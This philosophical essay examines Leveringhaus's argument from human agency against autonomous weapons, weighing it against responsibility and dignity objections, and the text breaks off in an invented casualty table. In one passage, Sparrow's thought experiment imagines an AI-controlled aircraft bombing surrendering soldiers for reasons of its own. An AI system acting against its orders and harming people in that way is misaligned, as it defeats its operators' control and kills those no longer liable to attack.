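# Leveringhaus's argument from human agency against autonomous weapons

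## Autonomous weapons and the objections from responsibility and dignity

The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus set out the argument from human agency against autonomous weapons in *Ethics and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). He argues that a weapon that kills with no human involved at the moment of attack removes the human ability to hold fire even when killing is permissible, and that this ability has moral value. Governments were already discussing a ban on such weapons at the United Nations when the book came out, and they still are. Another round of talks ended in November 2026 without settling whether any future measures would legally bind states, as CNA reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

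Leveringhaus makes his argument from human agency in the fourth of his book's five chapters, "Human Agency and Artificial Agency in War". Two other objections to autonomous weapons are prominent in the debate, one about responsibility and one about dignity. Leveringhaus thinks neither shows that these weapons are morally different from the ones armies already use, and his own objection is easiest to understand after seeing why he rejects them.

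### What an autonomous weapon is

An autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets without further human direction once people have programmed and launched it. Such weapons exist. Heller (2023) lists Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh as places where forces had attacked using weapons with a fully autonomous mode. Heller also describes Russia's Lancet drone, which circles a set area in Ukraine and then strikes a preselected target without human intervention.

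"Autonomous" has a narrow, technical sense here. In moral philosophy, an autonomous being acts for its own reasons, but as Leveringhaus stresses in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022), these machines carry out a programme that somebody else wrote.

Leveringhaus adopts the US military's terms, which classify weapons by the operator's role. When a human is in the loop, an operator makes each decision to attack, as with a remote-controlled drone. When a human is on the loop, the machine runs by itself while an operator watches and can override it. When a human is out of the loop, nobody stays on stand-by after launch. In 2016 Leveringhaus counted both on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop systems as autonomous, but his objection concerns out-of-the-loop weapons, and in 2022 he restricted the term to those.

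Many older machines also work without anyone steering them. Israel's Iron Dome, a missile-defence system, is heavily automated and legal. Leveringhaus separates automated from autonomous systems only by a rule of thumb. An autonomous system responds more flexibly to its surroundings, may learn from experience, and has more leeway in how it carries out its orders, which makes it harder to predict. His example is a weapon sent to find and destroy enemy tanks. Its programming lets it attack only tanks, but nobody can say beforehand which tank it will strike, or where or when.

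A human programmer decides to attack enemy tanks, which Leveringhaus calls the macro-choice. The machine then chooses which tank to strike, which is the micro-choice. Much of the dispute about autonomous weapons is over how much the micro-choice matters morally.

### The rules of war and the perfect machine

Philosophers of war distinguish whether a war is just from how it should be fought. Jus in bello is the set of moral rules for the fighting. These include distinction, under which soldiers may attack combatants but never civilians, and proportionality, which forbids unintended harm to civilians that is out of proportion to the military gain. Lazar (2017), in *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory*, traces the modern philosophical defence of these rules to Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars*. Walzer added that combatants who follow the rules fight permissibly, whatever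 their side is fighting for.

On Walzer's view, an enemy soldier is liable to attack, meaning that he has no moral claim against other combatants not to attack him, simply because he is a combatant. Civilians keep that claim. A revisionist school led by Jeff McMahan disputes this view, chiefly because it is hard to see how a soldier who defends his country against an unjust invasion has forfeited anything. Both camps nevertheless explain the rules of war by the rights that individuals keep or lose, as Dill and Shue point out in *Limiting the Killing in War*. Leveringhaus follows Walzer, mainly for convenience. This makes it harder for him to object to autonomous weapons, because if enemy combatants have no claim against attack, a machine that kills them does not violate their rights, and any objection must rest on some other wrong.

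A serious argument in favour of these weapons appeals to the same rules. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that robots could come to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, and so spare civilians. A robot need not protect itself, so it can wait in a doubtful case where a frightened soldier would shoot. It can take in more information before it fires, and it does not act out of anger. It also need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to interpret new information to fit what they already believe, which may have contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

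For the human side of the comparison, Arkin used a 2006 report from the office of the US Army's Surgeon General on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent reported mistreating non-combatants, by hitting or kicking them or by needlessly damaging property. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. This is good evidence that soldiers could behave better, but not that robots would do so. Arkin expected robots to be imperfect, and he listed distinguishing combatants from civilians among the "daunting problems" still unsolved. His claim is conditional. He wrote in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that if robots did come to outperform soldiers, there might even be a moral imperative to use them, and he backed a moratorium until the technology met international standards.

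One can dispute this humanitarian case on factual grounds. Leveringhaus himself doubted in 2022 that a machine could judge whether a given person is a combatant, and concluded that programming one to hunt people would break jus in bello. But this objection would no longer apply if machines overcame those failings. Heyns (2017), who as a UN special rapporteur had brought the subject before the Human Rights Council, asked two questions about autonomous weapons: can they do it, and should they do it? To isolate the second question, philosophers have to grant that the answer to the first is yes. They then ask whether it would still be wrong to let a machine kill lawful targets if it identified them perfectly. Leveringhaus calls this assumption an idealisation that may not match the weapons armies actually build, but he thinks the moral question requires it.

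### The responsibility gap

Robert Sparrow (2007) gives an influential reason for answering yes in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The machine does this for reasons of its own, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because of a targeting error or confused orders. A human pilot who did the same would face a charge of war crimes, but it is unclear whom a court should try here. Perfect target recognition would not solve this problem, since the machine has full knowledge of the situation when it drops the bombs.

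The programmers are hard to hold responsible, because they may have warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets, and a machine that learns from experience will come to act in ways they could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares them to parents whose children have left their care. Armies hold officers responsible when artillery shells land off target, but Sparrow thinks the comparison fails for an officer who sends out a machine that really chooses its own targets. The officer's orders no longer determine what the machine does, so he would be punished for a decision he did not control. To hold the machine itself responsible, we would have to be able to punish it, and punishment requires something that can suffer in a way that moves us. If engineers ever built such a machine, it would be a moral person, and its destruction in battle ought to trouble us as much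 as a soldier's death.

Sparrow's closest parallel to autonomous weapons is the child soldier. A child soldier acts independently enough that the commander does not control what happens, but understands too little to be held responsible for it.

Sparrow holds that fighting justly requires that someone can answer for each death, including the deaths of enemy soldiers. This is the least we owe them, and without it, he writes, "we treat our enemy like vermin". The relatives of the dead are entitled to know who is responsible and why, and nobody can prosecute a war crime for which no one is responsible. Sparrow allows that accidents happen in any war, but he rules out a weapon whose nature makes it typically impossible to find the responsible person. He ends with a dilemma in which either nobody answers for the dead or an officer answers for what he could not control.

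Leveringhaus has four replies, of uneven quality. He points out that besides blaming someone for what a machine has already done, we can make someone responsible for supervising it from now on, so a gap in blame may not be enough to make a responsibility gap. But a person with a standing duty to supervise is on the loop, as Leveringhaus more or less concedes, so the reply supports a different kind of weapon and leaves the objection to out-of-the-loop weapons unanswered.

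He also questions whether permission to kill depends on the killer at all. One tradition, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, bases permission on the intentions of the person who uses force. Another bases it on whether the target has become liable to attack through his responsibility for a threat. On this second view, killing a liable person can be permissible even if nobody could be held responsible for the death. This is a strong point against the idea that someone must be responsible for every death in war, but it doesn't apply to the column of surrendering soldiers in Sparrow's example, who pose no threat and are no longer liable.

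Leveringhaus's most important reply to the objection from responsibility concerns the risk that people take when they deploy an autonomous weapon. They cannot know exactly what it will do at a given moment, but they do know that it is likely to behave in ways they have not foreseen and that, in an extreme case, it may misapply force. By deploying it anyway, they impose a risk on everyone in the area. If that risk was unreasonable, they have been reckless, and it would be odd to excuse them because they did not foresee the particular disaster.

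Sparrow anticipated this reply. He grants that it works for weapons that are merely unpredictable, as he thought those of 2007 were, but his argument concerns machines whose decisions are in some stronger sense their own. So the two philosophers disagree less about responsibility than about what an autonomous weapon is. If it only carries out its programming, however erratically, Leveringhaus is right that someone can be blamed. Even so, recklessness is a lesser wrong than deliberately killing prisoners, and a court that convicted the officer of recklessness would still have nobody to convict of the deliberate killing.

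Finally, the states that fight wars can pay compensation. The United States compensated the victims of Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, whom prosecutors charged with murdering seventeen Afghan civilians, even though he had left his base without authorisation and acted outside the chain of command. This example shows that liability can extend beyond personal fault. But Sparrow was asking who could be blamed, and compensation from a state does not answer that question.

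### The dignity objection

Sparrow's remark about vermin points to the dignity objection, which holds that being killed by a machine's choice wrongs the person killed, whatever the consequences. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, holds that the machines would kill without any capacity to understand or respect the value of a human life. In a passage of its report quoted by Common Dreams, it insists that this concern would remain even if the weapons never made an error. Heyns said that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have power over life and death, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots recalls in *In Memoriam, Christof Heyns*.

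In 2016 Sparrow stated the objection more carefully. He started from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that even in war we must treat the people we attack as persons, so that some relation between human beings remains. A soldier who asks himself whether the person in his sights is a lawful target acknowledges that this person might have a right not to be shot. When a machine selects the target, it seems that nobody acknowledges that possible right.

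Sparrow then raised the obvious objection to his own argument. Perhaps the robot is just a tool, and the relation holds between its victims and the officer who launched it. That officer does not know whom she will kill, but neither does one who fires a cruise missile at coordinates a thousand kilometres away, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. He therefore turned to what the act expresses. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead man no suffering, but it is a war crime because it shows contempt for his humanity. What counts as contempt depends partly on shared understanding. Sparrow argued that most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone expresses a profound disrespect for human life, and he thought this enough to support a ban. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply in the same journal, argues that the contrast between these robots and accepted weapons is illusory.

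Leveringhaus argues similarly that the programmer, not the machine, makes the macro-choice that someone should die. The machine makes only the micro-choice to attack one enemy combatant and spare the two beside him, perhaps for no reason that anybody could reconstruct. A soldier who fires a mortar shell towards enemy positions may likewise kill several people or none, and we may never learn why a particular man died, beyond the fact that he was a combatant where the shell landed. If killing him with a mortar does not violate his dignity, it is hard to see how killing him with an autonomous weapon would.

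A critic might answer that the soldier firing the mortar at least knows what a life is, because he has one to lose. Leveringhaus sees this as a return to the killer-centred view of permission, and doubts that bomber pilots at high altitude meet the condition either. He takes more seriously the objection that some ways of killing are too cruel to use even on combatants, since international law bans blinding lasers. An autonomous robot with a flamethrower would be repugnant because of the flamethrower, and he finds it hard to show that autonomous delivery makes a lawful payload any crueller. If any of these accepted ways of killing offends against dignity, they all do, which would be an argument for pacifism.

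The mortar comparison is a good answer to the complaint that a machine picks its victims arbitrarily. It does not really answer Sparrow's 2016 version, which allows for the comparison and rests on what people take the use of a robot to mean. Against that version, Leveringhaus can offer only his general warning about the "Yuck factor", that people feel disgust at harmless things and none at some terrible ones. Sparrow could reply that contempt is a special case, because what an act conveys to others is part of what makes it contemptuous. That may be so, but the objection would then depend on public opinion, and both the insult and the wrong would fade if people grew used to robots that kill.

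In *Much Ado About Killer Robots*, Leveringhaus (2013) called the worry about machines deciding over life and death one of three fallacies in the debate, along with the beliefs that armies would use robots for every task and that robots would make war free of risk. He wrote that a robot is not a moral agent whom we could praise or blame, and that soldiers do not choose their targets either, because they act under orders just as the machine acts on its programming. In his book three years later, he based his own objection on soldiers' ability to refuse orders, which machines lack.

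## Leveringhaus's argument that a machine cannot decide to hold its fire

Soldiers have often declined to fire on an enemy even when they had orders to. Leveringhaus takes this from history and builds his idea of human agency in war on it: a human agent can refuse to carry out an order. An autonomous weapon has only what he calls artificial agency. It acts on its surroundings and changes them, as a soldier does, but once it has picked a target it will attack. He thinks this difference matters morally even when the target is a combatant whom a soldier would be permitted to kill. His argument runs as follows:

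1. Morality usually permits a soldier to kill an enemy combatant, but does not require it.
2. Pity, mercy or doubt can make it better not to kill, even when killing is permissible.
3. A person who controls the weapon at the point of force, the moment at which it actually strikes a target, can act on such reasons.
4. An out-of-the-loop weapon cannot. It will carry out its programming.
5. So an army that replaces the person with such a weapon gives up something of moral value.
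6. So the army needs a strong justification for doing it.

The last two steps follow only if the ability to hold fire is valuable in itself, or if people use it often enough to matter. Leveringhaus assumes, for the sake of argument, that the weapon has no other shortcomings and complies fully with the laws of war.

### Permitted but not required

Walzer holds that an enemy combatant has no moral claim against attack. This permits soldiers on the other side to attack him but does not oblige them to, just as a creditor may collect a debt on the day it falls due or decide to wait.

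The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn thinks the whole argument depends on the premise that soldiers have no moral duty to kill, because the ability to hold fire would be worth little if they had one. Misselhorn (2024), in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, attributes the opposite view to Arkin, who would let a robot kill only where it was obliged to. Such an obligation would have to come from military necessity, of which Arkin recognises five degrees. Misselhorn objects that a duty either holds or does not, so something that comes in degrees cannot create one. She adds that firing on a single convoy will hardly decide a war.

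Her point about degrees is unconvincing, since some duties are plainly weightier than others. The point about the convoy is better. If little depends on one attack, it is hard to see why a soldier would be morally bound to make it. But sometimes a great deal depends on one attack, and then he may well be bound to make it. Leveringhaus can accept this, because his premise needs to hold only in the usual case. Military law can punish a soldier who disobeys a lawful order, but this doesn't affect the premise, which is about morality.

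Leveringhaus bases the second premise, that it can be better not to kill, on what he calls the common-sense view that killing is rarely desirable, even when it is permissible. He thinks this is especially true in war, where people become targets merely by being combatants. Many of them die because they were in the wrong place, without having done anything.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes a case that seems to support this in his book *Army of None*. As Drone Wars UK's *Book review* retells it, a girl of five or six herding goats walked around Scharre's team in the mountains of Afghanistan in 2004. The soldiers realised that she had a radio and was reporting their position to Taliban fighters. The laws of war allowed them to shoot her, because anyone who takes part in hostilities is a lawful target, whatever their age, but they did not shoot.

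The case shows that the law permits some killings that nobody should carry out, but it less clearly supports Leveringhaus's argument. A small child is hardly responsible for the threat she poses, so she may not be morally liable to attack, in which case shooting her would be wrong and not just regrettable. The argument needs a target whom the soldier is morally permitted to kill.

### The naked soldier

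He finds one in Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars*. Walzer collected five cases in which a soldier had an enemy in his sights and did not want to shoot, because the enemy suddenly looked human and vulnerable. One enemy soldier was lighting a cigarette and another was basking in the spring sun, according to The Past's *War Classics*.

The best-known case comes from the poet Robert Graves, an officer in the First World War. Graves was looking through a telescopic sight when he saw a German soldier taking a bath behind the enemy lines. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to the sergeant beside him, who shot the German. In another case, George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, held his fire when a half-dressed man ran along the top of a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. He had come to Spain to shoot at "Fascists", but a man holding up his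 trousers seemed to him a fellow creature.

The bathing German had not surrendered and was not wounded, and he might be back in uniform with a rifle within the hour. Under Walzer's rule, soldiers are "subject to attack at any time", so Graves would not have wronged him by firing. Even so, few readers will think that Graves made a moral mistake by refusing. The German was still a combatant, but Graves now saw him differently. In Misselhorn's summary of Leveringhaus's chapter, a naked soldier's vulnerability makes him appear mainly as a fellow human and not as an enemy.

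Suppose an out-of-the-loop weapon takes Graves's place, programmed to attack enemy soldiers and able to recognise them perfectly. It identifies the bather as a combatant, establishes that there are no civilians nearby, and kills him. The programmer's macro-choice was lawful and the machine made no error. But after the launch, nobody could have looked at the man in the bath and decided to leave him alone.

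The sergeant complicates the example because he killed the German after Graves declined to, so Graves's refusal saved nobody. Anyone who counts only lives will see no difference between this and the version in which a machine fires. Leveringhaus has to say it was valuable that either man could have spared the German and that one of them declined to kill him, and that this value is missing when the machine fires.

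A programmer could forbid the weapon to attack naked men. It would then spare the bather but kill the man with the cigarette, unless someone had anticipated him too. Arkin's proposed robot would go further and hold its fire whenever an attack would break the laws of war. According to Misselhorn, an operator could override this restriction only if a second person authorised the order. So a machine can hold its fire in the ordinary sense, but not when its rules allow the attack and its orders require it, as in Graves's situation.

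*What's so bad about killer robots?* (2016), an article Leveringhaus published in the same year as his book, explains this by describing these weapons as executors of targeting decisions that their human programmers have made. This description also helped him argue against the dignity objection, but it means that nobody can refuse to kill once the programmer has finished. The programmer may not be able to predict when, where and whom the machine will kill, but this unpredictability gives the machine no reason to spare anyone.

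The example works only if killing the bather is permissible. Some military ethicists now hold that soldiers should attack only those who pose a direct threat. If they are right, a weapon that killed the bather would break a moral rule, and engineers could try to build that rule into the next version. Leveringhaus came close to this view in 2017, when he credited Walzer with the idea that soldiers' shared experience of vulnerability has produced norms against killing naked soldiers. But his argument is stronger if sparing the bather is an act of mercy that no norm demands, because a programmer can write down a norm in advance far more easily than an act of mercy.

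### Refusing an order and reconsidering a decision

Cantrell (2021), in *Arguments for Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems*, quotes the 2016 article's claim that killer robots lack "the ability to do otherwise: not to shoot the target". Leveringhaus has defended this ability in two ways, which protect slightly different things.

One defence concerns the freedom to refuse. In passages that Cantrell quotes, Leveringhaus calls the human capacity for mercy, pity and empathy "morally relevant and worthy of protection", and says that the freedom not to pull the trigger is essential for "retaining our humanity" in war. Misselhorn reports that in his book Leveringhaus gives this freedom intrinsic value, or value in itself. If so, an army of soldiers who could each refuse to kill has something valuable that an army of machines lacks, even if those soldiers nearly always obey.

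Leveringhaus gave his other defence in a 2017 post for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), *Distance, weapons technology and humanity in armed conflict*. He wrote that the decision to kill someone is among the gravest anyone can make, so people should have a chance to reconsider it, even when the target is lawful. He did not mean that they should always spare the target, and gave the example of a hostage-taker who threatens a child.

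The ICRC post distinguishes physical distance, psychological distance, causal distance (the number of steps between a decision and a death) and temporal distance (the time between them). Leveringhaus argues that causal and temporal distance make it hard to change one's mind. A drone operator may sit thousands of miles from his target, but he sees the target and the aftermath, and some operators report post-traumatic stress. The person who programmes an autonomous weapon sees neither, because the machine carries out every step of the targeting once it is deployed.

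Closeness does not guarantee mercy either. In Rwanda in 1994, Hutu extremists thought of their neighbours as cockroaches and killed them face to face. Mercy is possible when a human being applies the force, but that person may not show it.

The two defences lead to different demands on the weapon. Suppose an officer launches an autonomous weapon at dawn against an enemy unit, and learns at noon that the unit is about to desert. If she cannot call the weapon back, she has lost the chance to reconsider. A recall signal would restore that chance, and the weapon would then no longer be fully out of the loop. But unlike Graves, who saw the man in the bath, she still would not see her target, and so would have no occasion to feel pity.

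The case for a chance to reconsider is therefore easier to accept, and its requirement is easier for engineers to meet. Anyone who has made a serious decision too quickly can see its point, whatever they believe keeps us human. The case for the freedom to refuse requires more, because a person must face each target, and it relies on a value that a critic can deny. In 2022 Leveringhaus did not separate the two arguments. He wrote that out-of-the-loop weapons make it "impossible to revise a decision to kill", and then explained the value of revising it by appealing to pity, empathy and mercy.

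### Why rights cannot be the whole of morality

Graves would violate no one's rights by shooting the bather. If rights were all that mattered morally about a killing, there would be no moral reason to spare the man. Leveringhaus must therefore assume that "rights do not always tell the whole moral story".

The assumption is plausible outside war. A creditor who insists on payment from a family that will go hungry takes only what they owe him, but it would be better if he waited. Philosophers call an act supererogatory when it is good to do but not wrong to leave undone, and sparing the bather looks like such an act.

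In *What's so bad about killer robots?* Leveringhaus uses this point to criticize just war theory. Walzer's followers and the revisionists both tend to reason only from individual rights. Theorists who do so ask whether the target was liable and whether the harm to civilians was proportionate. If the answers are satisfactory, it doesn't matter to them whether a soldier or a machine did the killing. Leveringhaus thinks it does matter, and that the role of rights in our thinking about war is therefore a wider problem for the theory.

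Leveringhaus's challenge seems fair as a criticism of what just war theorists have chosen to write about, but it does not refute them. They use rights to settle which killings are permissible, and most of them could agree that a permissible killing may still be one that a decent person would avoid. The harder question, for Leveringhaus as well as for them, is how much such considerations should count when nobody's rights are at stake. States usually ban a weapon to protect someone from a wrong, but on his account the combatant whom the machine kills has not been wronged.

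### How the argument differs from the other two objections

This separates the argument from human agency from the objections about responsibility and dignity.

| | Responsibility | Dignity | Human agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is lost? | Someone who can answer for the death | Recognition of the target as a person | The human ability to hold fire |
| Is the target wronged? | Yes, according to Sparrow | Yes | No, if he is liable to attack |
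| Would perfect accountability cure it? | Yes | No | No |
| Could lives saved outweigh it? | Not for Sparrow, who makes responsibility a condition of fighting justly | No, on the usual view of dignity | Yes, if the gain is large enough |

Misselhorn describes a "responsibility advisor" proposed by Arkin. Before a mission, the system tells the operators that they are morally responsible for it and asks them to accept by entering their names and duty numbers. Misselhorn doubts that anyone can take on responsibility at the push of a button. But if the system did work, and a named officer answered fully for everything an out-of-the-loop weapon did, that would resolve Sparrow's complaint but not Leveringhaus's. The officer who answers for the bather's death still could not have spared him once the weapon was on its way.

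The argument is easy to confuse with the dignity objection, as Cantrell does when he takes Leveringhaus to mean that killing without any possibility of mercy disrespects the dignity of the person killed. The 2016 article's talk of retaining our humanity partly encourages this reading. But in the passage Cantrell quotes, Leveringhaus says that the enemy has no claim against the soldiers who attack him, and that what deserves protection is the human capacity for mercy. That capacity belongs to the attacker. In 2022 Leveringhaus said explicitly that the argument does not depend on an account of human dignity.

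Many moral philosophers hold that nobody may violate one person's dignity to produce a greater total benefit for others. If Cantrell were right, no number of lives saved could justify the weapons. Leveringhaus accepts that his own argument is weaker on this point, and that armies might permissibly give up some human agency in exchange for fewer deaths.

### A high bar, and a different worry

Leveringhaus has become more cautious over the years. In the 2016 article he wrote that the replacement of human agency by artificial agency "should be resisted". In the ICRC post a year later he wrote that the chance to reconsider was a strong moral argument against developing and deploying weapons with automated kill chains, in which the machine carries out every step from finding a target to striking it. By 2022 he concluded only that those who defend the weapons bear the burden of proof, because something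 is lost when a machine replaces a person at the point of force. They must show that the humanitarian gains are high, but he did not say how high. He also wrote that none of the three objections is a knockdown argument.

Leveringhaus then set aside the perfect machine that hunts people. He thought armies were more likely to want autonomous weapons for targets that a machine can recognise reliably, such as submarines, radar stations and tanks. Nobody programs these weapons to kill particular people, but they can still kill people by accident, and he came to regard accidental killing as the more serious problem.

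Leveringhaus argues, as in his reply to Sparrow, that sending out such an unpredictable weapon is reckless. He thinks the risk is unreasonable in most of the places where states have recently fought, though he makes an exception for very remote areas. An autonomous tank might run over a civilian on the way to its target, and a submarine might mistake a boat full of refugees for an enemy vessel. A robot that learns from experience might start classifying children in general as threats after one child has thrown a rock at it. He suspects that precision weapons have already encouraged such carelessness, because armies trust them enough to use them over crowded cities.

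Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that soldiers are unpredictable too. Leveringhaus answers that machines would not replace soldiers one for one, so machine errors would occur alongside human ones. He also argues that machines in 2022 were unlikely to do any better than soldiers, and that a fully armed weapons system can do far more damage than a single soldier. The point about damage proves little by itself, since it applies equally to a crewed bomber. The point about performance depends on the technology of the time, and he concedes that engineers may eventually overcome its limits. If they did, the charge of recklessness would no longer apply, but the argument from human agency would, because he designed it for a weapon that makes no mistakes.

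The two arguments do share a concern about what happens after launch. Leveringhaus asks how an operator could regain control of an autonomous submarine on the high seas, especially once it was clearly malfunctioning. Without an answer, he fears, such weapons could outlast the war like landmines, but in much better fighting condition. An officer who wanted to spare the submarine's next target out of pity would face the same difficulty as one who had found a fault in its software, since neither could recall it.

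## Is the ability to hold fire worth keeping?

Even if an autonomous weapon takes away a soldier's ability to hold fire, an army may lose little. Sparing the enemy is wrong when a soldier ought to shoot, and the freedom to spare people also allows soldiers to murder them. If the machines saved lives, it would be strange to refuse them to preserve a freedom that soldiers may seldom use.

### When a soldier ought to shoot

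Leveringhaus raises the first difficulty himself. Misselhorn reports that Leveringhaus's book discusses a bank robber who takes a hostage. Leveringhaus does not think it would be right to let the robber get away out of compassion, and he treats killing the robber as self-defence extended to another person. Heller's *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* quotes a wartime example from Leveringhaus's 2016 article, in which he says that pity may be out of place towards a genocidal militia on its way to a massacre.

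Misselhorn doubts that the hostage case is one of self-defence. A woman whose life is in danger may kill her attacker, but she may also choose not to, as long as nobody else comes to harm. Someone who can free a hostage only by killing the captor is under much more pressure to kill. Misselhorn argues that if this pressure amounts to a duty, the ability to do otherwise has no intrinsic value in that situation, because it is only the ability to fail in one's duty.

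She tries to avoid the problem by arguing that military necessity cannot create a duty to kill because it comes in degrees. But something that comes in degrees can still create a duty once it is serious enough, as when a patient's fever is so high that a doctor must admit them.

Misselhorn also mistakes the source of the duty to shoot. Suppose a soldier guarding a village sees a gunman aim at people queuing for water, and only a shot will stop him. Killing the gunman may make no difference to the war, so there is almost no military necessity. The soldier must still shoot, because he is there to protect the people in the queue and they will die if he does not. He owes this duty to the civilians, so Misselhorn's point about military necessity does not affect it.

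Leveringhaus's argument still holds, but in fewer cases. The bather Robert Graves saw through his telescopic sight was threatening nobody at that moment, whereas the people in the queue would suffer if the soldier spared the gunman. A machine that guarded the village and fired only at someone about to kill a civilian would remove a freedom that no decent soldier would use. Leveringhaus assumes a machine that makes no mistakes, so one cannot object that a human guard might notice that the rifle was a stick. His argument is therefore strongest against weapons that hunt combatants who pose no immediate threat.

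Misselhorn attributes to Arkin the idea of a robot that would kill only where killing is obligatory. If engineers could build it, Leveringhaus would have little reason to object to it. It would also seldom fire, because in ordinary fighting soldiers may attack most targets or leave them alone.

Misselhorn adds that when a killing is permissible but not required, someone must decide whether to carry it out and take responsibility for the decision. That seems right, but it does not settle when the person must decide. A programmer who orders an attack on every tank in a valley has already made such a decision and can take responsibility for it. Leveringhaus must also claim that the decision should remain open to change until the weapon strikes.

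### Fear, anger and bias

Heller accepts that machines cannot feel pity and that a soldier may choose to spare a lawful target. But he thinks keeping soldiers for this reason does more harm than good, because people who can feel pity also feel fear and anger, and act on prejudice.

Heller begins with civilians, whom pity cannot protect when soldiers mistake them for combatants. He cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. Where armed forces kill civilians on purpose, pity has already failed. Heller cites the Early Warning Project, which tracks mass killings and in 2023 listed 20 conflict zones where more than 1,000 civilians a year were being deliberately killed. Soldiers can refuse an order to commit a massacre, but he thinks they are far more likely to obey it. Programmers might be able to build a machine that never attacks anyone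 it has identified as a civilian, whatever its commander orders.

The figure for misidentification is a good reason to want better sensors, but the massacres are a weaker reason to want autonomous weapons. A government that orders its soldiers to kill civilians can also order its programmers to leave out the safeguard, and the machine will then kill civilians when directed to. Soldiers may seldom refuse such orders, but under such a government their refusal is one of the few protections civilians have.

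Heller's case about enemy soldiers relies on another of Walzer's examples. At Anzio in the Second World War, some British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring weather, unaware that he was exposed to their fire. They decided to scare him away. Their sergeant told them they should have killed him, because he would now tell his friends where the British trenches were. Heller adds that the German may have gone on to execute prisoners or murder Jews. If enough soldiers spared the enemy, he argues, their side would lose, which would be bad if that side was defending itself against aggression.

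The speculation about the German's later crimes proves little, since he may just as well have deserted the next day. The sergeant's complaint is stronger, because he could foresee the risk. But Leveringhaus never claimed that mercy was without risk or that soldiers should always show it. If a weapon that shoots every lawful target had been used at Anzio, nobody there could have weighed the risk to the trenches against the man's life.

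A weapon system could preserve a soldier's freedom to spare people while restricting his freedom to murder them. In Arkin's design, as Misselhorn describes it, one person can stop an attack, but two are needed to override the machine's refusal to attack. This requires a human on the loop, and Misselhorn doubts that anyone can watch a screen for hours and then intervene within seconds. Still, the bad behaviour that Heller documents is a reason to limit whom soldiers can attack, but not to stop them from calling off an attack.

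Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that critics of autonomous weapons need only hold that a machine is not sensitive to vulnerability and has no conception of what a life is worth, not that soldiers are good. They also accuse Heller of comparing real soldiers with ideal machines. Part of his evidence that machines can tell real guns from fake ones came from a company's promotional video for a scanner meant for shopping malls and hotels. As an example of real use, they cite Project Maven, an American targeting system with which an operator could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour.

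They are right about the promotional video, but machine vision keeps improving, and Leveringhaus's argument assumes a perfect machine anyway. Heller answers in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that he never required perfection. In his view, an army may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if it can show that the weapon would obey the laws of war there at least as well as soldiers would. He expects some weapons to pass this test soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in dense cities.

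Renic and Schwarz answer the point about fear and anger more directly in an earlier article, *Crimes of Dispassion*, where they argue that some of the worst killing in history was cold and systematic. In Vietnam, American commanders measured success by the body count, which rewarded soldiers for killing anyone who could pass for an enemy. Renic and Schwarz adopt the psychologist Herbert Kelman's idea that routine weakens moral restraint, because people who make fewer decisions have fewer occasions to question what they are doing. They fear that autonomous weapons would make killing even more routine.

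The Vietnam example is a good answer to anyone who thinks that removing anger from war removes the main cause of atrocity. But the killers there were human beings who were free not to pull the trigger, and the body count still corrupted them. The example is a reason to keep the moments when soldiers might have doubts, but it also shows that an army can teach them to ignore those doubts.

### How often soldiers hold their fire

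Leveringhaus wrote in 2022 that soldiers have often not engaged the enemy, even under orders, but he gave no figures. The best-known figures come from the US Army historian S.L.A. Marshall. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), Marshall claimed that only about 15 per cent of the men in an average American infantry company fired their weapons in a typical Second World War action, and seldom more than 25 per cent in the most aggressive companies. He thought an ingrained reluctance to kill was a large part of the reason. Marshall said his figures came from group interviews with soldiers shortly after combat. In 1988 the historian Roger Spiller reported that Marshall's surviving notes contained no sign that he had collected such statistics, and many historians now distrust the numbers.

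Heller, by contrast, cites a figure that 90 per cent of soldiers in Vietnam shot at the enemy during combat, and concludes that nearly 90 per cent of soldiers will kill when the law allows it. But shooting at the enemy is not the same as killing him. The figure also measures how many soldiers fired, not how often they held fire, so even a soldier who fired in every battle of his tour may have let one enemy go.

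Marshall's figures would be poor evidence of mercy even if he had counted properly. A soldier may fail to fire because he is terrified, can't see anyone, or doesn't want to give away his position. Motives are unclear even in the famous cases. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) quotes a passage from George Orwell's memoir in which he admits that he was a poor shot and unlikely to hit a running man at a hundred yards. He says that he held his fire "partly" because the man was holding up his trousers.

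Nobody knows how often soldiers spare a lawful target out of pity. If the ability to hold fire matters only because it saves lives, this is a serious gap in Leveringhaus's case. If the ability is valuable in itself, soldiers need not use it often for it to matter. Similarly, surgeons have to ask patients before a life-saving operation even though few refuse. The comparison is limited, though, because patients have a right to be asked, while on Leveringhaus's account enemy soldiers have no right to mercy.

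### Trading the ability for lives

Leveringhaus allows a trade-off that a dignity objection would forbid, because on his account the machine's victim has no right that would rule it out. An army loses something good when it replaces its soldiers with autonomous weapons, but it is allowed to give that up for something better.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose an army has to take a river crossing, and its planners can forecast the deaths exactly.

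| Expected deaths (invented figures) | Attack by soldiers | Attack by out-of-the-loop weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians | 30 | 10 |
| Attacking soldiers | 40 | 0 |
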